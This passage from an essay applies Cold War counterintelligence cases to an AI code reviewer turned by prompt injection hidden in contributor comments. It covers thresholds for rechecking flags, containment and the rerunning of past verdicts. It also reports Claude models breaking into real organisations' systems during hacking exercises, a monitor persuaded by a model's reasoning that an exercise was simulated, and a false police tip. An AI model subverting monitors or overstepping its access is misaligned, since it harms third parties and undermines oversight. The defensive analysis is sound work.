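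*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a recheck takes one hour of staff time and an uncaught compromise takes 200 hours to repair, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. If the recheck finds only half of all compromises, it prevents half as much damage, and the threshold rises to about 1 per cent.

A flag can therefore be worth following up even when it is almost certainly wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, 100 of which compromised the monitor, only 0.8 per cent of the known-answer check's flags were right. Rechecking every flagged document would waste 9,990 hours on harmless ones, but it would catch 79 compromises and save 15,800 hours of repairs. Rechecking all 100,000 documents by hand would take more time than it saved, because only 0.1 per cent of them compromised the monitor.

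Some detectors raise too many false alarms even for this rule. In the 2026 tests on long documents, DataSentinel caught every attack on code reviews but also flagged 54 per cent of the clean ones. If one submission in 1,000 subverts the reviewer, only about 0.2 per cent of the flags from such a detector are correct, which is below the threshold. A company with 1,000 honest changes a week would spend about 540 hours a week rechecking the flagged ones, enough work for more than 13 full-time staff.

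If automatically rerunning the reviewer without the contributor's comments takes the equivalent of one minute of staff time, the threshold falls below 0.01 per cent. It is then worth rerunning the reviewer on every submission, flagged or not, and reserving the hour of human work for those where the verdict changes.

A clean recheck should also reduce suspicion, which Nosenko's interrogators never allowed. Suppose a recheck detects 90 per cent of compromises and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases. A clean result is then about a tenth as likely after a compromise as in a sound case (0.10/0.95). This reduces a 0.8 per cent probability of compromise to about 0.08 per cent, well below the threshold for another hour of work, so the company should approve the change.

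Removing the reviewer requires much stronger evidence. If removing it needlessly would add 1,000 hours of manual review and leaving it in place would risk the same 200-hour loss, the threshold is 1,000/1,200, or 83 per cent. One doubtful flag is far too weak to meet it. The threshold would fall if the company found a text that reliably subverted every copy of the reviewer, because a contributor could reuse the text and cause a much larger loss.

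Building suspicion into the model also has a drawback. The warnings that Dong and colleagues inserted into a model's reasoning, for instance, blocked attacks but made the larger of their two models slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Code review is harder still, because a comment explaining why strange-looking code is safe may be helpful or may be an attempt to mislead the reviewer. A reviewer that rejects every such comment will frustrate honest contributors and lose information it needs. The company can measure this by including helpful comments in its planted cases and counting how many sound code changes the reviewer rejects because of them.

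### Who should judge

A case officer may win a promotion for recruiting an important source, and can no longer claim that success if the source proves false. Orleans suggests that "the hunger", case officers' desire for a spectacular coup, may have been one reason the CIA did not examine GTPROLOGUE more harshly. SOE's Dutch section similarly explained away its own agents' missing security checks. The team that runs a company's code reviewer may likewise want a clean record, since a confirmed compromise could delay its product and embarrass its managers.

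Handing the decision to a security team does not remove the problem, because people whose job is to find attacks gain from finding them, as Bagley's medal suggests. Heuer also noticed that professional habits influenced which evidence people trusted. Counterintelligence officers looked for anomalies, while officers who handled intelligence reports judged a source by the value of his information.

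*What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?* (Ehrman, 2024) argues that experienced counterintelligence analysts should work inside the team running a case. Ehrman worked in this field at the CIA and blames serious losses partly on the agency's habit of filling counterintelligence posts with short-term staff. His best example is Ghost Stories, an operation against Russian illegals in the United States that lasted more than a decade. Specialists took part from the start, and the operation ended with the arrest of all the illegals. But one success cannot prove his argument, and Bagley went wrong despite being a counterintelligence specialist himself. Ehrman admits that for 30 years he accepted the common view that double agents were a waste of effort, until he studied enough cases to see how much damage they could do.

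His advice still makes sense for the company. Someone who understands prompt injection should help investigate a suspicious approval, because a general manager may not know which details matter. But the final decision should go to someone whose career does not depend on the outcome.

The CIA's 1969 review of Nosenko offers a good procedure. The Soviet division chose three experienced officers with different opinions. Each could nominate any anomaly he thought important, and the other two had to address it. This reduced hundreds of supposed contradictions to 14. The officers split two to one in Nosenko's favour, and the one who still thought he was false had become much less confident.

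Heuer similarly recommended that, in any serious dispute, one officer should assume the source is innocent and try to explain the evidence on that basis. The memorial *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, by Vaart and Bruce (2018), traces his best-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, to the Nosenko case. He had come to see the main papers on both sides of that case as lawyers' briefs that selected evidence to support a conclusion. His method instead requires an analyst to set out the possible explanations and compare the evidence for each.

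When an approval looks suspicious, the company could list three explanations: the comment subverted the reviewer, the reviewer made an ordinary mistake, or the code is sound. Investigators should write down what each explanation predicts before rerunning anything. If the comment was responsible, deleting it should sharply reduce the approval rate. If the reviewer can't recognise the flaw, the rate should hardly change. The rate should also hold if the code is sound, so a person or an isolated test has to check whether there is a flaw.

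The company can also test its investigators. It can mix planted attacks and harmless changes into the flagged submissions without telling investigators which are which, then count how many attacks each investigator misses and how many harmless changes they mistake for attacks. This will soon identify any investigator who clears everything or suspects everything.

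## What to do when a monitor has been turned

Once investigators confirm that a comment turned the code reviewer, the company still has to deal with the verdicts people have already acted on. The CIA had this problem after Aldrich Ames betrayed its Soviet agents. The KGB forced some of them to cooperate, replaced others with its own people, and used both to send Washington a mixture of true and false information. CIA officers knew or suspected this, but passed on many of the resulting reports without a warning.

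### Reports from controlled sources

In December 1995, CIA director John Deutch made public the main findings of a damage assessment. The assessment team had identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994, many of them from agents whom Moscow controlled. Some carried warnings, but 95 did not. According to the Washington Free Beacon, 35 of the 95 came from double agents and 60 from suspected ones. These reports went to the Pentagon and in some cases to Presidents Reagan and Bush, and at least one reached Bill Clinton before he took office. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that 11 had gone to presidents, while Deutch put the number at "at least three".

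The agency's rules required a warning on such reports. The officers who wrote the source descriptions apparently thought they had screened out the disinformation, and they feared that a warning would distract readers from valuable intelligence. Benjamin Fischer, the former CIA historian, argues less charitably that the Soviet division kept running agents it knew were frauds in order to hide the loss of its genuine ones. Both motives may have played a part.

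Deutch called the affair "a major intelligence failure". The CIA's inspector general held 12 people responsible, including three former directors, who replied that they had known nothing about the reports. Deutch publicly criticised seven officers but not the directors.

The harm was harder to establish. Members of Congress suggested that an inflated picture of Soviet strength had influenced weapons purchases worth billions of dollars, including the F-22 fighter. A Pentagon review found no purchase or policy that the tainted reports alone had determined. Specter quoted a defence official who put the cost of accelerated purchases at about $200 million. Deutch judged that the reports had at most a marginal effect on purchases, but said they had played a "substantial role in framing the debate". Specter and his deputy, Bob Kerrey, objected that the team had not examined every suspect report.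 A fuller review might not have settled the matter, because nobody can know how the debate would have gone without the false reports.

The officers' readers could not allow for a risk they did not know about, even if the officers were right that much of the information was accurate. A company whose turned reviewer still judges most changes correctly will also be tempted to keep quiet about it.

### Records and a planned ending

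Begoum had recommended better habits in 1962. Officers were to record exactly what classified information a double agent passed to the enemy, who had approved its release, and when. They were also to keep a dated list of every assignment the enemy gave the agent, and to reread the file periodically, because new information could reveal facts they had ignored, misinterpreted or wrongly connected.

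He also wanted officers to decide early how an operation would end. Simply dropping a double agent could leave "an unsupervised hostile agent in place".

For each verdict, the company should keep the exact submission, the model version, its instructions, any notes it could read, the date, and a list of the people and systems that received the verdict. The list of recipients is easy to forget, but without it the company won't know whom to warn. Storing text costs little, though an employer that screens résumés may have to delete personal data before it discovers an attack.

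The company should also decide in advance who can suspend the reviewer and what will replace it. Staff could review urgent changes while other changes wait, but few companies could work like that for a month. When the company retires a reviewer, it must revoke the reviewer's authority to approve changes and its access to other systems.

### Keeping a known double

Begoum gives several reasons why services sometimes kept running an agent after learning that the enemy had turned him back against them. If the enemy had arrested the agent, continuing the operation might keep him alive. The service could also learn how the enemy ran its double agents and what information it would give up to make them credible. Other aims were to mislead the enemy, waste its time, or hide another operation. Begoum compares this to playing poker against a professional who has marked the cards but presumably doesn't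 know that you can read the marks too. The service loses this advantage if it forgets that the enemy controls the agent, or doesn't tell the people who rely on his reports.

The company can learn about an attack at much less risk than an intelligence service using a captured spy. It can give the hostile comment to an isolated copy of the reviewer, change a few words at a time, and see which ones affect the verdict. The copy never has to interact with the attacker, so the company doesn't need to give away real information to keep up a deception, and it has no prisoner to protect. If the reviewer's weights are sound, the company is mainly studying the text of the comment.

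A closer equivalent to running a known double is to let the contributor keep submitting changes and believe the reviewer has approved them. This might reveal what he wants and which other accounts he uses. But he can inspect the released software for his flaw, so the company would have to fake a release or find an excuse for leaving his changes out. Most companies would do better to block him and keep the text he submitted.

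### Containing the damage

The company should first stop acting on the reviewer's verdicts. It can hold changes awaiting release and relabel recent approvals as "unverified". Next, it should copy the submission, the logs and the reviewer's stored notes before clearing the notes, because they may be the only evidence of how one submission influenced later verdicts. It should then clear every note written since the adversarial text could have arrived, even those that look harmless, because one corrupted note may have influenced the next.

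The company then needs to find the earliest date the compromise could have begun. It can search its archive for the hostile text and reworded versions. The earliest match shows that the attack had started by then, but the search may have missed an earlier version with different wording. The number of verdicts in doubt depends on what the text could reach.

| What the attacker corrupted | Verdicts in doubt |
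|---|---|
| One submission, read by a reviewer without memory | Those on submissions containing the text or a variant |
| The reviewer's stored notes | All since the text could first have reached the notes |
| The reviewer's instructions | All since the instructions could have changed |
| The model's weights | All since that version entered service |

The CIA's damage assessment team sorted Soviet agents in a similar way. If Ames admitted betraying an agent who then kept reporting, the team treated that agent's reports as suspect. It argued most about the agents he might have betrayed. It accepted, with some reservations, reports from agents whom neither Ames nor Moscow seemed to have uncovered. The company could likewise sort submissions into those that contained the hostile text, those the text might have influenced, and those it could not have reached.

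The company should tell people who relied on the doubtful verdicts about the problem before it finishes checking. It can give them the dates and a list of the affected changes, and explain that "unverified" does not mean "wrong". Some recipients will undo sound changes, but they can decide for themselves whether to take that risk.

### Rerunning past verdicts

If the owner of a monitor has kept the model and the input, it can roughly recreate the monitor's state from before it was turned and ask it the same questions again. An intelligence service cannot do this with an agent the enemy has turned.

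Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the records, sometimes after editing the evidence. One model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Nobody had planted hostile text in these exercises, but rerunning a monitor can also show whether a suspicious approval was typical or a fluke.

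The company needs the original model version for this kind of test. If a vendor has withdrawn it, a changed verdict may be due to the replacement model rather than the hostile text.

Correcting past verdicts requires a reviewer that has not been turned. The same submission will probably turn an identical copy of the first reviewer, so the company should remove the submission's comments, use a different model, or give the new reviewer evidence from isolated tests. It should also withhold the first reviewer's explanation, which could persuade the new one. In Anthropic's tests, one type of monitor missed the most serious incident because the written reasoning of the model it was monitoring persuaded it that the exercise was a simulation.

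### Working through 280,000 verdicts

Suppose a large code-hosting service's AI reviewer gives 20,000 verdicts a day, and the service discovers that hostile text got into the reviewer's notes 14 days ago. All 280,000 verdicts since then are in doubt. One person working full time would need about 160 years to check them by hand at an hour each. If a sound reviewer takes 15 seconds per verdict, 100 copies of it could rerun them all in about 12 hours.

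Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the attack, since models vary from run to run and a new reviewer may have different standards. The service can estimate how many by also rerunning verdicts from before the attack. If 2 per cent of those change, compared with 2.5 per cent of the suspect ones, the extra 0.5 per cent amounts to about 1,400 verdicts. This is a rough estimate of how many verdicts the attack affected, provided the two periods had similar submissions. It doesn't show which of the 7,000 changed verdicts were due to the attack.

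The service should therefore start where an attack is most likely or would do the most harm. It might sort the verdicts like this:

| Group | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions from the attacker's account or linked accounts, or containing similar text | 400 | A person examines every one |
| Other approved changes to login, payment or encryption code | 9,600 | Several reruns each, and a person examines any doubtful result |
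| All other verdicts | 270,000 | One rerun each, more where the verdict changes, and staff examine a random sample |

Within each group, changes that customers already use should come first. An account's long history is no reason to put its submissions last. The random sample should include rejections as well as approvals, because the attack may have led the reviewer to reject honest work, much as the CIA discarded a genuine volunteer on GTPROLOGUE's word.

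If staff examine 300 randomly chosen verdicts from the last group and find none that the attack corrupted, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of corrupted verdicts is about 1 per cent, so as many as 2,700 could remain. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers that number to about 270. If staff find six corrupted verdicts in 3,000, the best estimate for the whole group is 540, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 1,200.

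These figures hold only if staff recognise the corrupted verdicts they review. Even a sample of 3,000 would probably miss a handful of targeted attacks.

### How long discovery can take

Fourteen days may be optimistic. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

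That search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the records, was fast but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, about 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had missed the January case because it left out the relevant records, and a better reviewer would not have fixed that. A company that sets the date of compromise too late will also leave relevant records out of its search.

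Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour, including a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made one such submission on 18 July, when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives, but the department called the delay "unacceptable". If a monitor gave 20,000 verdicts a day, a 72-day delay would leave 1.44 million to reconsider.

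### Periodic rechecking

Regular checks can shorten such delays. Graves compares them to the periodic reinvestigation of officials with security clearances. She proposes that intelligence agencies recheck each model against current threats, changes in its training, newly discovered failures, and its current work. A counterintelligence officer inside the agency would track which data each model used and which reports it helped shape.

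If a model proved unreliable, the agency would have to find out what was in those reports, which decisions had relied on them, and which judgments to reopen. Graves points out that a vendor can patch its model but "cannot recall an intelligence estimate". The 1995 dispute suggests that this will be difficult even with good records, because a report can influence a debate without determining any one decision. Graves does not say how often agencies should recheck their models or how much they should spend on it.

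The most useful times to recheck the code reviewer are after a new model version, a change in its instructions, or the discovery of a new kind of hostile text. In the last case, the company can search its archive for similar text and rerun the matching submissions. It could also rerun a few hundred archived submissions each month, in case a vendor has changed a rented model without telling its customers.
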